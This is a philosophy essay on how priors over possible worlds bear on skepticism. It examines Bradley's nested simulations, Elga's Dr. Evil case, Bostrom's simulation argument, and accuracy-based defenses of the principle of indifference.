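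Even if something outside causes both shadows, it might be a projector rather than a cube. Similarly, a single computer could cause all your experiences. A preference for common causes therefore supports belief in something beyond experience, but it does not show whether that thing resembles what we seem to see.

### Bradley's nested simulations

Bradley's main argument concerns rivals that add something to an ordinary-looking world. He sorts possible worlds into levels. A Level 1 world has only one universe, and nobody there ever has enough computing power to build a realistic simulation. In a Level 2 world, someone builds a simulation containing people who mistake it for reality. In a Level 3 world, some of those people build a simulation of their own, and so on. The level depends on how deeply the simulations are nested, so a world with two separate simulations built in the original universe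 is still Level 2. Dreams, demons and vats can be layered in the same way.

Bradley assumes for simplicity that only people in simulations are deceived, so in a Level 1 world your senses are roughly right. There is a first level but no last one, so by the bounded-asymmetry argument Level 1 is more probable than any single deeper level.

He then sets that argument aside and gives the levels equal probability to see what follows from the numerousness argument. Suppose we consider only Levels 1 and 2, and universes can differ only in whether Newton's laws hold. Level 1 has two possible worlds, each with probability 1/4. Level 2 has four, because the laws can hold in both universes, only the first, only the second, or neither, and each has probability 1/8. Each ordinary world is therefore twice as probable as each skeptical one.

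Both advantages concern individual rivals, but to be confident that you are not deceived, you need the ordinary world to be more probable than all its rivals combined. In the Newton example, each level still has half the probability. Finding that Newton's laws seem to hold does not favor either level. At Level 1, it leaves one world with a weight of 1/4. If you are in the simulated universe of a Level 2 world, it leaves two worlds with a weight of 1/8 each, so the totals are still equal. The numerousness argument makes each skeptical world less probable by counting more of them, which does not lower their combined probability.

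The bounded-asymmetry argument affects the totals, but it doesn't determine how fast the probabilities shrink from one level to the next. If the levels have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the ordinary world gets 1/2 and its rivals together get 1/2. If the probabilities are 0.1, 0.09, 0.081 and so on, the ordinary world is still the most probable single level, but its rivals together get 0.9. In general, if each level is r times as probable as the one before, Level 1, the ordinary world, gets 1 − r.

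| Each level's probability relative to the previous one (r) | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | All levels above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9/10 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.081 | 0.9 |
| 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| 1/10 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.009 | 0.1 |
| 1/1,000 | 0.999 | about 0.001 | about 0.000001 | 0.001 |

Bradley says the simulated possibilities together will be more probable than the ordinary world, and concludes that the arguments support the ordinary world only weakly. His assumptions don't require this, as the last two rows show. They allow any value of r below 1, so the ordinary world's probability could be 10% or 99.9%.

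The last column also slightly overstates the skeptic's share, because a Level 2 world contains undeceived people in its original universe, and you might be one of them. How likely that is depends on how we divide a world's probability among the people in it. Bostrom's simulation argument concerns this question, since it relies on the possibility that simulated people greatly outnumber others. Bradley points out that his series at least lowers the prior probability of living in a world with many simulated people.

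### How large the advantage has to be

Hasan agrees that justified belief in the ordinary hypothesis requires it to be more probable than all its rivals together, not just more probable than each. He is inclined to think that it is, but argues only that it is far better than the traditional skeptical hypotheses. Rinard thinks it does not meet this requirement. According to Cabrera, she argues that there are more ways for your experiences to mislead you than for them to be accurate, so by the principle of indifference you should be more confident that things are not as they seem. Cabrera replies that the principle applies only when we have no reason to favor any alternative, and that simplicity is a reason to favor the ordinary world. This reply defeats the argument for equal probabilities, but as Bradley's series illustrates, the ordinary world may be more probable than each rival and still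 less probable than all of them together.

To see how much of an advantage would suffice, suppose there are k kinds of deception, such as vats, dreams and demons, and that each layer can be of any kind. Each added layer makes a world r times as probable. There are k ways to add one layer, k² ways to add two, and so on, so the ordinary world's share is

$$\frac{1}{1 + kr + (kr)^2 + \dots} = 1 - kr$$

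provided that kr is less than 1. With four kinds of deception and r = 1/10, the ordinary world gets 60%. To reach 95%, each layer must make a world at least 80 times less probable. With forty kinds, the figure is 800.

Whether simplicity can supply such a factor depends on how we measure it. If a layer of deception adds ten bits to a world's shortest program, it makes the world 1,024 times less probable, which would be enough even with forty kinds. A machine built to deceive you in detail seems likely to need far more than ten bits. But a layer can also add no bits, because a world's program has to specify only its laws and starting conditions, not what follows from them. If the laws of an ordinary universe lead, after billions of years, to engineers who build simulations, the program contains no extra instructions for the engineers or their computers. Such a world is at Level 2 in Bradley's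 series, yet its program may be no longer than that of a world in which nobody builds a computer. Counting universes, as Bradley does, avoids this result, but then we need a reason to care about the number of universes rather than the length of the laws.

Skeptical worlds that need a separate rule for each image are much easier to dismiss. If each rule takes ten bits, 100 images require 1,000 bits, and the total grows with every new image. Hasan suspects that a simpler hypothesis's advantage over its rivals increases with the amount of data, and for these rivals he is right. But a rival that generates all its images from one model has to specify that model only once, so further experience does not increase the ordinary world's advantage over it.

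If Bradley's arguments about priors are combined with Huemer's argument that few deceivers would produce experiences like yours, a modest advantage in the priors may be enough to favor the ordinary world. In the series where the ordinary world has a prior of only 0.1, its rivals share 0.9. If your experience is a thousand times less likely on each rival than in the ordinary world, the rivals' combined weight shrinks to 0.0009 against 0.1, and the ordinary world ends up with a probability of about 99%. Nearly all of this confidence comes from the factor of a thousand, which is a judgment about what deceivers would probably do. The simplicity prior is needed only to keep the rivals from starting with an overwhelming share.

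## Worlds that contain many observers with your evidence

Priors over complete worlds determine how probable each world is, but not which person you are within it. This matters if a world contains several people whose experiences are exactly like yours. A centered world is a possible world with one person and one time marked, representing who you might be and when. Suppose you know the whole history of the universe but have lost track of whether today is Monday or Tuesday. Only one possible world fits what you know, but two centered worlds do, one for Monday and one for Tuesday.

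A restricted version of the principle of indifference applies only to such cases. In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, Elga calls two centered worlds similar if they belong to the same possible world and the people marked in them cannot tell their situations apart. He claims that similar centered worlds deserve equal credence. For example, O'Leary is locked in the trunk of his car and knows that he will wake briefly at 1:00 and again at 2:00, without remembering the first awakening. When he wakes, he should give each time a probability of one half.

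### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

Elga's main example is Dr. Evil, who is about to destroy the Earth from a base on the moon. He receives a message from the Philosophy Defense Force, which never misleads anyone. The Force has created a duplicate of him, who is reading the same message in a replica of the base. The Force will torture the duplicate unless he surrenders within ten minutes. Both Dr. Evil and the duplicate remember a lifetime of being Dr. Evil. Elga concludes that Dr. Evil should be 50% confident that he is the duplicate, and should surrender.

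To show that the figure must be exactly half, Elga describes a man named Al, whom researchers duplicate while he sleeps. Al and the duplicate wake up in indistinguishable states. During the night the researchers also toss a coin with a 10% chance of landing heads, which has no effect on the duplication. Elga makes three claims about Al's credences when he wakes:

1. His credence in heads should be 10%, because he knows the chance and has learned nothing about the toss.
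2. It should still be 10% on the supposition that he is Al, because the duplication happens the same way after heads or tails.
3. It should also be 10% on the supposition that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate.

By claim 2, "tails and Al" is nine times as probable as "heads and Al". By claim 3, "tails and the duplicate" is also nine times as probable as "heads and Al". So the two tails possibilities are equally probable, and since tails has a probability of 90%, each gets 45%. "Heads and Al" gets 5%, which leaves 5% for "heads and the duplicate". Al should therefore be 50% confident that he is Al (45% + 5%).

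Claim 3 is the controversial one. Elga defends it with a variant in which Al wakes up if the coin lands heads, the duplicate wakes up if it lands tails, and the other stays in a coma. Whoever wakes therefore knows that the condition in claim 3 holds. Elga holds that this person has neither gained nor lost information about the toss since going to sleep, so their credence in heads should stay at 10%.

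### Objections to the derivation

Feraz Azhar, Alan Guth and Mohammad Hossein Namjoo argue in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario* that this reasoning is circular. Whoever wakes in the coma case knows that they are Al if and only if the coin landed heads, so any opinion about who they are is also an opinion about the coin. Let *a* be Al's credence that he is Al before he takes this connection into account. Bayes' theorem then gives

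$$P(\text{heads} \mid \text{heads and Al, or tails and duplicate}) = \frac{0.1a}{0.1a + 0.9(1-a)}$$

If *a* is 0.5, the result is 10%, as Elga says. If *a* is 0.9, it is 50%. Claim 3 is true only if Al already gives both identities equal credence, the very thing Elga set out to prove. The three physicists and philosophers still consider equal credence a reasonable default when nothing favors either identity.

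Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, also rejects the default. He distinguishes risk, as in roulette, where we have good reason to assign a particular probability, from uncertainty, as with a nuclear attack this century, where we do not. In his view, Al's identity is uncertain, and when Al wakes in the coma case, his opinion about the coin becomes uncertain too. Similarly, suppose Jane knows that Mack rolled a fair die to choose which of six horses to back. Before the race, she should assign a probability of 1/6 to the die having landed two. Then she learns that Mack's horse won. The die landed two only if horse number two won, and she knows nothing about horses, so she no longer has a precise probability for the die either. Al could treat both identities alike by assigning each the same interval of probabilities, such as 0.2 to 0.8, instead of 1/2.

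Weatherson's other objection is that if Dr. Evil made infinitely many duplicates of Morgan and numbered them, her probability of having any particular number would be zero, although she certainly has one. This violates countable additivity, as equal weights on an infinite list of worlds do.

Builes, in *Center Indifference and Skepticism*, answers that we can apply the restricted principle only when a world contains finitely many people with your evidence. He also doubts that intervals avoid arbitrariness, because no reason favors 0.2 to 0.8 over 0.3 to 0.7. The only non-arbitrary interval runs from 0 to 1, and on the usual account, someone who assigns that interval to being Al is not more confident that 2 + 2 = 4 than that they are Al.

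Builes also gives a reason to apply indifference only within a single possible world. Two centered worlds within the same possible world differ only in which person is you, so neither can be simpler or explain more than the other, whereas two different possible worlds can differ in both respects. This answers Schwarz's complaint that there is no more reason to care whether two of your duplicates share a world than whether they share a city.

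### How much skepticism remains

Under the restricted principle, your probability of being deceived has two factors for each world:

$$P(\text{deceived} \mid E) = \sum_w P(w \mid E) \times \frac{d_w}{n_w}$$

Here *n* is the number of people in world *w* who have your evidence E, including you, and *d* is the number of them who are deceived. P(w | E) is the prior of *w*, rescaled so that the probabilities of all worlds containing at least one person with E add up to 1. If there are three such worlds, with priors of 0.18, 0.018 and 0.002, the priors add up to 0.2, so rescaling multiplies each by five.

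| World | Prior | Rescaled prior | Deceived share | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary person with your experience | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| One ordinary person and nine vat duplicates | 0.018 | 0.09 | 9/10 | 0.081 |
| One brain in a vat and no ordinary person | 0.002 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |

The probability that you are deceived is 0.091, or about 9%. The restricted principle supplied only the 9/10. It does not apply to the third world, the kind that traditional skeptics describe, because that world contains nobody else you could be. The third world adds little to the probability of deception only because its prior is low. If the three worlds had equal priors, that probability would be (0 + 0.9 + 1)/3, or about 63%.

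The calculation also counts each world once, however many people in it have your experience. Some philosophers instead count a world once for each such person. The second world would then count ten times, and the probability of being deceived would rise to about 45%. Elga's principle is compatible with both methods.

Schwarz thinks the restricted principle lets skepticism back in. You are probably not very certain that the universe will never contain a brain in a vat with your experiences. If it does contain one, you should be very uncertain that you have hands, so you should not be very certain now that you have hands. He adds that a skeptic with enough skill and money could win any argument by building such vats.

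The formula limits how much duplicates can raise your probability of being deceived. If you are 10% confident that you have exactly one duplicate and that it is in a vat, this adds 5 percentage points. At the same confidence, a thousand vat duplicates would add almost 10, and no number could add more than 10. A skeptic who relies on duplicates therefore needs evidence that they exist. Elga borrows a story from Hartry Field in which a maintenance man dusts some brains in vats and notices that their program is called "maintenance man dusts brains in vats." The man has good reason to worry, but only because he has found evidence that he has duplicates.

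### Bostrom's simulation argument

Bostrom (2003) offers evidence of this kind in *Are you living in a computer simulation?* He considers advanced civilizations that could run ancestor-simulations, which are detailed simulations of the people who lived before them, and assumes that a sufficiently detailed simulation of a brain would be conscious. He estimates that simulating all of human mental history would take 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations, and that a computer with the mass of a large planet could perform about 10⁴² per second. The simulation would therefore use at most about a millionth of the computer's capacity for one second.

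Let f_P be the fraction of civilizations like ours that reach this stage, f_I the fraction of those that are interested in running ancestor-simulations, and N the average number that an interested civilization runs. If each simulation contains about as many people as the original history did, the fraction of people with human-type experiences who live in simulations is

$$f_{\text{sim}} = \frac{f_P \, f_I \, N}{f_P \, f_I \, N + 1}$$

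If one civilization in a thousand becomes able to run ancestor-simulations, one in a thousand of those is interested in doing so, and each interested civilization runs a billion, there are on average 1,000 simulations per civilization. In that case, 99.9% of people with experiences like ours are simulated. Bostrom concludes that at least one of three things is true: almost no civilizations reach the stage where they can run these simulations, almost none that reach it run many of them, or almost everyone with experiences like ours is simulated.

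Bostrom then adds what he calls a bland indifference principle. If you know that a fraction x of people with human-type experiences are simulated, and nothing about your experiences bears on whether you are one of them, your credence that you are simulated should be x. This is broader than Elga's principle because the people need not have the same experiences. Bostrom compares it to learning that x% of people carry a DNA sequence with no noticeable effects. Without a test, you should be x% confident that you carry it. Birch, in *On the simulation argument and selective skepticism*, calls the principle a bold further step and notes that Bostrom's case for it is independent of his case for the three alternatives.

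In *The Simulation Argument FAQ* (2025), Bostrom denies that his argument is a version of Descartes's demon or the brain in a vat. Those arguments start from doubt and ask for a reason to give it up, whereas he starts from our ordinary beliefs, including those about computers, and argues that they give us reason to accept the three-way conclusion. He assigns a "substantial probability" to our living in a simulation but does not conclude that we do. Assigning a low prior to brain-in-a-vat worlds therefore does not answer his argument. To be confident of not being simulated, someone has to think that few civilizations run these simulations, which is a claim about the future of technology.

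One might object that if we are simulated, our evidence about computers concerns only the simulation, so the argument undermines itself. Bostrom replies that if we are simulated, the third alternative is true, and if we are not, the evidence is sound and supports the conclusion that at least one of the three alternatives is true. His reply seems right, but it would not satisfy traditional skeptics, who deny that he has any evidence about computers in either case.

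### Other times and other universes

Bostrom's simulations may all lie in the future, and Builes argues that this matters. Eternalists think that past, present and future things all exist, while presentists think that only present things do. Suppose you discover that over the history of the universe there will be countless brains in vats with experiences exactly like yours. For an eternalist, these brains are part of the same reality as you, so the restricted principle implies that you are probably one of them. For a presentist, Builes argues, a hypothesis about which time is present is a hypothesis about which possible world is actual. The principle then does not apply across times, and a presentist can dismiss future brains in vats as others dismiss merely possible ones.

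Builes applies this to Boltzmann brains, which are conscious brains that form when particles come together by chance in the right arrangement. The leading model of the universe arguably implies that, over a long enough future, they will vastly outnumber ordinary observers. In his view, this threatens presentists only if many Boltzmann brains with the same experiences as them exist now.

But presentism only replaces a question about shares with a question about priors. Suppose your experience fits a thousand possible present moments, and the person having it is in a vat at all but one. A presentist who gives these moments equal weight will be 99.9% confident of being in a vat. Builes's principle permits equal weights but does not require them.

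Modal realism, which David Lewis defended, goes further than eternalism and holds that every possible universe exists just as ours does. Some of these universes contain people who have seen the sun rise as often as you have but will not see it rise tomorrow. If all these universes together make up a single world, the sum in the formula has only one term, so unequal priors over worlds can no longer favor the orderly universes, and only the share of your duplicates whose predictions fail would matter.

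Peter Forrest raised a similar problem in 1982, arguing that modal realism conflicts with Occam's razor. According to Builes, Lewis first replied that each universe is a separate world, so the actual world does not contain all the people whose inductions fail. Builes considers limiting indifference to people in your own world as arbitrary as limiting it to people on your own planet. Lewis also replied that infinitely many people's inductions fail and infinitely many people's succeed, so it is unclear that indifference favors failure.

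Builes answers with an argument much like his theorem about a lawful world and its uncountably many rivals, except that here the rivals are universes that exist. For every positive number r, one universe shares our past and ends r seconds from now, but only one shares our past and obeys a given deterministic law forever. Each contains someone with your evidence. If you give equal credence to being each of these people, that credence must be zero, and so must your credence that the law holds in your universe forever, however well it has fitted the evidence so far.

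Like the theorem, this result concerns only an exact law, not everyday predictions. The argument also requires indifference among infinitely many people, so anyone who answers Weatherson by restricting the principle to finite cases cannot use the argument.

### Ten worlds of ten people

Elga's principle leaves open how to divide a world's prior among people with different experiences. In *Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability*, Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues examine a stronger principle, on which everyone in a world gets an equal share of its prior. In their model, ten worlds each contain ten people, who have the same ten experiences from world to world, one each. Nine people in every world are deluded, and the one who is not has a different experience in each world. Whatever your experience is, one person in each world has it, and nine of those ten people are deluded. If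 the worlds have equal priors, you should therefore be 90% confident that you are deluded, even though nobody else in your world shares your experience.

Favoring some of the ten worlds does not solve the problem, because the probability of being deluded before any evidence is 90% in each world and therefore 90% overall. A prior that makes people with one experience less doubtful makes people with the others more doubtful. To be confident of not being deluded whatever you experience, you would need to give most of the prior to other worlds, in which few people are deluded. Alternatively, Elga's weaker principle lets you give the one undeluded person 99% of each world's prior, which would make you 99% confident of not being deluded.

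Dogramaci and colleagues consider a general bias of this sort, which gives deceived people less of a world's prior than undeceived people. One motive is that some reasons for trusting yourself, such as that you must do so to inquire into anything, are not reasons to think that other people are undeceived. If each deceived person gets a hundredth of an undeceived person's weight, the probability of being deluded in the model falls from 90% to about 8%.

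The bias can make the prior probability of heads on a fair coin toss less than one half. On Monday, someone correctly sees that their room is green. They die, and a fair coin toss determines who exists on Tuesday. After tails it is another person who correctly sees a green room, and after heads it is a person in a white room that looks green under green light. Suppose that heads and tails are equally probable given that it is Monday, as they should be before a fair toss. The three undeceived possibilities then have equal weight and the deceived one has a hundredth of that, so the prior probability of heads is 1.01/3.01, or about 34%. Anyone who uses this bias to escape skepticism has to explain why that probability should not be one half.

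### Whether these probabilities have right answers

Adlam (2024), in *Against Self-Location*, thinks that rationality doesn't require any particular division of a world's probability among people with the same experiences. If you wake up without an alarm and wonder what time it is, your credences should reflect the physical process that determined when you woke. But no process placed you in Dr. Evil's body or his duplicate's, so once you know all the facts about both of them, your credences have nothing further to reflect.

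Bostrom defends his principle by pointing out that if almost everyone is simulated and everyone bets on being simulated, almost everyone wins. Adlam answers that this matters only if you care equally about everyone's winnings. Suppose five copies of you are assigned the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10 and given food in proportion to their numbers, and each must bet on its own number before it sees how large it has grown. If every copy bets on 1, the most copies win, but someone who cares about copies in proportion to their mass would have every copy bet on 10. Similarly, you might not care whether Boltzmann brains win their bets, because they won't last long enough to enjoy the money.

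Builes also argues that any credence other than one half would put you in a strange disagreement with your duplicate. If you are 90% confident that you are the original, your duplicate is 90% confident that they are, although you both have the same evidence. Adlam replies that this is a problem only if the evidence supports one answer, which is the point in dispute.

Adlam's view makes skepticism about duplicates optional. In the example with three worlds, you could assign any share of the second world's probability, from none to all, to being deceived, so your total probability of being deceived could be anything from 1% to 10%. You would be free to ignore the nine vat duplicates, and a skeptic would be equally free to be sure of being one of them if the second world is actual. Neither choice affects the 1% from the world with a single brain in a vat. That 1% depends on the priors over whole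 worlds, and Adlam allows that reason may constrain those priors.

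## Defending unequal weights to a skeptic

Anyone who expects the sun to rise, or is confident of having hands, gives some possible worlds more prior probability than others. Simplicity and explanation are possible reasons for doing so, but a skeptic can ask why a simple world is more likely to be the actual one. The fact that simple theories have usually succeeded doesn't answer the skeptic, because we learned it from experience, and experience doesn't change the relative probabilities of worlds that fit it equally well.

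### Some priors are simply reasonable

In *Skepticism and Wacky Priors*, Chappell suggests that people with skeptical priors are simply unreasonable. These include the counter-inductivist and the person who thinks we are more likely to be living in a vat than in the world we believe in. Chappell hopes that general principles, such as coherence, systematic unity and simplicity, explain what is wrong with their priors. If no principle does, it may be a brute fact that some priors are rational and others are not. Chappell considers this a wild claim, and thinks it would be a very lucky coincidence if the one correct prior were ours. But Chappell adds that there may be worse things than dogmatism.

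The coincidence can seem like a reason for doubt. The economist Robin Hanson argues that you have no reason to think your beliefs are more accurate than other people's unless you have some reason to think that whatever produced your prior tracked the truth better than whatever produced theirs. Chappell replies by imagining that someone tosses a coin and, if it lands heads, will tamper with your brain so that you become incoherent without noticing. It lands tails, and the next day you believe as usual that 2 + 2 = 4. It would be silly to lower your confidence to 50% because of the toss, since you still have good reason for the belief even though you narrowly avoided the tampering.

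The story shows that a lucky person can still be justified, but the counter-inductivist can tell the same story, because their prior also supports itself. The two cases also differ because you can check that 2 + 2 = 4 by counting, whereas any check of a prior relies on some prior.

Builes complains that any particular bias toward regular worlds would be arbitrary. If a regular future deserves more probability than a chaotic one, should the split be 60–40 or 90–10? One answer is that rationality can limit the split without fixing an exact figure. Schwarz, in *An alternative model of permissivism about epistemic risk*, proposes a range of rational priors that all give skeptical scenarios low credence but differ in how low. After seeing 17 green birds on an island, a cautious person might be 80% confident that the next bird will be green and a bolder person 90%, and both would be reasonable.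 This seems a good answer to Builes, since we don't usually think a standard is baseless because its boundaries are vague. But the skeptic objects to having their own prior excluded from the range, and Schwarz doesn't try to derive the range from anything the skeptic accepts.

### Any coherent prior is allowed

Subjective Bayesians permit every coherent prior. On their view, neither trusting induction nor rejecting it is a mistake. This answers a skeptic who says that your confidence in having hands is irrational, because the skeptic would need a rule that excludes your prior, and coherence does not exclude it. You can give this answer without claiming any special insight into which worlds are likely.

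The problem is that anyone can use the same defense. A person can coherently believe that the Earth is flat, whatever the photographs show, by starting with enough confidence in a conspiracy to fake them. Most of us think this person is weighing the evidence badly, but the subjective Bayesian cannot agree. The defense also gives you no reason to hold your prior instead of theirs, which is what the skeptic asked for.

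### Huemer's regress argument

A skeptic might object to all of these priors by arguing that we can only learn probabilities from experience. For example, we believe a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads because we have seen many coins. Huemer thinks we cannot learn every probability this way.

Suppose you infer from a series of past tosses that the next toss has a 50% chance of landing heads. The past tosses do not entail this, so they can only make it probable. According to Huemer, your inference is justified only if you have some justification for thinking that they make it probable. That is another judgment about probability, and you can't simply observe that it is true, because a probability doesn't look or sound like anything. If you infer it from further observations, you need justification for thinking that those observations support it, and so on. The chain cannot go on forever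 or run in a circle. So if any judgments of probability are justified, some are justified independently of experience.

Someone could deny that an inference requires justification for a belief about support, for example by holding that the inference only needs to be reliable. A skeptic could also deny that any judgment of probability is justified. But a skeptic who says that you are probably deceived, or that the next raven is as likely to be white as black, is making such judgments and so cannot give this second reply. The argument seems to succeed against this skeptic.

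But it does not tell us which probabilities we know. The judgment that all worlds are equally probable would also be independent of experience, and Huemer includes the principle of indifference among the things we know this way. He mentions another source, our ability to reason. When you infer that the next raven will be black, you take the earlier ravens to support this, and Huemer thinks that such judgments must provide justification if inferences are to justify anything. That could favor learning priors over equal weights, but an inductive skeptic denies that such inferences justify their conclusions.

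### Preparing for the worst case

Some philosophers have tried to derive equal weights from the cost of being wrong. Williamson (2018), in *Justifying the principle of indifference*, makes four assumptions about this cost:

- Full belief in a truth costs nothing.
- The cost rises as your confidence in the truth falls.
- The cost of your attitude to a proposition depends only on your confidence in that proposition.
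- Costs on independent questions add up.

Only a logarithmic cost satisfies all four. If you gave probability q to what turns out to be true, your loss is

$$L = -k \log q$$

where k is a positive constant. If you don't know the chances, you can't calculate your expected loss, but you can choose the degrees of belief for which the worst possible expected loss is smallest. Williamson shows that with no evidence these are equal probabilities for all the basic possibilities, which are the most specific ones you can express.

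The universe with three outcomes and eight worlds illustrates this. We can measure the loss in bits, counting only the loss on complete worlds.

| Prior | Loss if the world is AAA or BBB | Loss if it is one of the other six | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight on the eight worlds | 3 bits | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| Carnap's equal weight on structures | 2 bits | about 3.6 bits | about 3.6 bits |

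Carnap's measure does better in the uniform worlds, but the rule depends only on the worst case, so it selects equal weights. Any other prior gives at least one world a probability below 1/8, and if that world is actual, the loss is more than 3 bits.

The argument assumes a finite list of basic possibilities. If you can distinguish only an ordinary world from a vat, it gives each a probability of 1/2. If you can distinguish ten kinds of vat, the ordinary world gets 1/11. This is the problem of partitions again, because the probabilities depend on your vocabulary. If the basic possibilities are complete worlds, the result is the skeptic's prior, which rules out learning from experience. Williamson adds that your beliefs should match any chances that your evidence reveals, but equal weights give you no way of learning those chances from samples.

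It is also unclear why we should prepare for the worst case. Moving from Carnap's measure to equal weights raises the loss by one bit in the uniform worlds and lowers it by about 0.6 bits in the others. Whether that is an improvement depends on how probable the uniform worlds are, which is the question we were trying to answer. Someone who already thinks them probable has no reason to make the move.

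Williamson prefers a practical reading of the argument, on which the losses are harms that come from acting on your beliefs. On the alternative reading, the losses measure inaccuracy. That reading conflicts with evidentialism, the view that a belief is epistemically rational if and only if it is compatible with the evidence, because equal weights go well beyond the evidence. The practical reading does not help the skeptic much, because it would show only that confidence in the ordinary world is imprudent, whereas the ambitious skeptic says that it is unjustified. Such confidence may not even be imprudent. If you are in a vat whose computer runs in a regular way, believing that you have hands will serve you about as well as it would outside.

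### Pettigrew's change of mind

Richard Pettigrew used to defend equal weights on grounds of accuracy. *Laws of Credence and Laws of Choice* (2017) points out that this defense relies on Maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In *Learning is a Risky Business*, Myrvold (2017) objected that the resulting credences make it impossible to learn from experience. He also found that a rule averaging the best and worst cases permits some learning, but not the kind we would expect.

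Pettigrew (2021), in *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality*, no longer thinks that reason requires equal weights. His example is his six-year-old godson, who knows the names of the three candidates in the 2020 US presidential election and almost nothing else. Pettigrew once held that the boy should give each candidate a third. He now asks why the boy should not divide the possibilities into "Joe wins" and "Joe loses" and give each a half. His new theory lets people differ in how much they care about their best, worst and intermediate results. Very cautious people should have equal weights, but people more willing to risk inaccuracy may have other priors. Pettigrew (2022), in *Priors that Allow You to Learn Inductively*, concludes that reason must permit equal weights, and the inductive skepticism that comes with them, but does not require them.

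Schwarz, in *Pettigrew on epistemic risk and the demands of rationality*, thinks this permits far too much. Pettigrew assumes that it doesn't matter in which worlds a set of beliefs does well or badly, as long as the list of results is the same. So if he permits a prior, he also permits every rearrangement of it. Carnap's measure, for example, gives AAA and BBB a probability of 1/4 each and the other six worlds 1/12 each. If we give 1/4 each to AAB and BBA instead, then after two As, a B is three times as probable as another A. With a similar rearrangement, the experience of walking in the rain could be strong evidence that Russia has invaded Mongolia. Schwarz calls the assumption "insane" because it gives skeptical worlds as much importance as sensible ones.

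Schwarz explains the failure by distinguishing two kinds of requirement. Structural requirements, such as coherence, concern how your beliefs fit together. Substantive requirements concern what counts as evidence for what, e.g. that an experience of rain supports the belief that it is raining. He thinks that considerations of accuracy can help with the structural requirements but cannot supply the substantive ones. This seems right for any argument that treats all worlds alike, since premises that ignore the differences between worlds cannot support a bias toward worlds where experience is a good guide.

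### Ignorance without equal probabilities

If Norton is right that complete ignorance is not equal probability, the skeptic's prior doesn't represent the neutral starting point it seems to. Benétreau-Dupin (2018), in *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles*, lists three conditions that Norton thinks a representation of ignorance should meet:

- It should not add up the way probabilities do. If you know nothing, you should not be three times as confident in a range of values that is three times as wide.
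- It should stay the same when we describe the possibilities in another way.
- It should treat a claim and its denial alike.

For example, equal weights on worlds violate the last condition because, in the model with ten outside facts, they make you almost certain in advance that your senses will get something wrong.

Norton's view therefore undercuts both the skeptic's probabilities and common-sense confidence. Benétreau-Dupin tries to stay closer to Bayesianism by representing ignorance as a set of priors that disagree. You update each prior separately, and your opinion is whatever they have in common. Suppose the odds your priors give the ordinary world against a vat range from a thousand to one in favor to a thousand to one against. An experience that both worlds entail doesn't change any prior's odds, so the range stays the same. The same happens with prediction if, for every point,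 the set includes a prior that expects a switch there, so anyone who starts completely ignorant in this way remains so, however many ravens they see.

To avoid this, we have to leave some priors out of the set, and a skeptic will ask why we excluded them. Defenders of common sense can reply that complete ignorance is the wrong starting point. Having no evidence before experience doesn't mean we have no reasons of any kind, and Huemer's regress argument, if sound, shows that we have some.

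### Better evidence than a brain in a vat

Externalists about evidence try to answer the skeptic without a biased prior. They hold that, unlike a brain in a vat, you can see that you have hands, and that this evidence rules out the vat hypothesis even if your prior gave it as much weight as the ordinary hypothesis.

In *Evidential externalism as an antidote to skepticism?*, Schwarz tests this with an example. He rolls two dice out of your sight and puts a wax apple on his desk if both land six. Otherwise he puts out a real apple that looks the same. You know this arrangement. The dice land three and four, so you are looking at a real apple. If your evidence includes the fact that the apple is real, you can conclude just by looking that the dice did not both land six. That seems wrong, since the chance of a double six was 1/36 and the apple's appearance gives you no evidence about the dice.

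An externalist could reply that your evidence is weaker in this case because you could so easily have been looking at wax. Schwarz therefore changes the case so that the apple is wax only if the third and fourth decimal digits of the gravitational constant are both 9. They are 4 and 3, and the universe would be very different if gravity were that much stronger, so the apple could not easily have been wax. Yet you still cannot learn digits of the gravitational constant by looking at an apple. Schwarz thinks the same goes for radical hypotheses, so if you had some credence in being a brain in a vat, your perceptual experience doesn't entitle you to drop it to zero.

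Schwarz also argues that externalists need a biased prior anyway, because even facts about real ravens don't entail the color of the next one. He sees no good reason to accept such a bias for induction and science but not for perception. An inductive skeptic would reject the bias, but an externalist who is only worried about being a brain in a vat would presumably accept it.

### Who has to prove what

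None of these replies would convert a committed skeptic. Builes compares the skeptic to someone who thinks the Earth is flat, whom we might also fail to persuade without losing our own justification. He credits Roger White with the phrase "the problem of the problem of induction," which refers to the difficulty of saying what the skeptic's positive argument is. In *The Problem of the Problem of Induction* (2015), White finds that several ways of stating the worry depend on assumptions that do not survive scrutiny.

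Skeptics who say that the ordinary world is improbable need a prior that makes it so. Equal weights on complete worlds would do this, but skeptics must then defend both treating complete worlds as the alternatives and giving them exactly equal weights.

The skeptic has less to prove if they remain agnostic and say only that nothing justifies your prior over its rivals. White thinks the most disturbing argument for inductive skepticism is of this kind, though neither of its two steps involves a prior. The first step is that you could not be justified in thinking your inductive methods reliable without using them, and using them cannot justify them. The second is a principle that *The No Free Lunch Theorem* takes from White: if you consider whether the methods that led you to a belief are reliable, and you are not justified in thinking that they are, then you are not justified in the belief.

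White's own answer was the claim that far more sequences are friendly to induction than unfriendly, which the no-free-lunch theorem refutes. Still, it does seem hard to design a sequence that keeps misleading an inductive reasoner, who stops making predictions when no pattern holds up. Barnett and Li, in *Fool Me Once*, explain why this proves nothing. They describe a rule that predicts the same outcome, say A, until it is wrong once and then never predicts again. Give it a point for each correct prediction and take one away for each error. In the universe with three outcomes, it scores 3 in AAA, 1 in AAB, 0 in the two worlds that begin AB, and −1 in the four that begin with B. No world costs it more than a single point, yet with equal weights its average score is

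$$\frac{3 + 1 + 0 + 0 - 1 - 1 - 1 - 1}{8} = 0$$

The rare large successes exactly balance the frequent small failures, and the same is true of inductive rules. Otherwise, as Barnett and Li point out, induction would be a winning strategy at a fair roulette table with equal numbers of red and black pockets.

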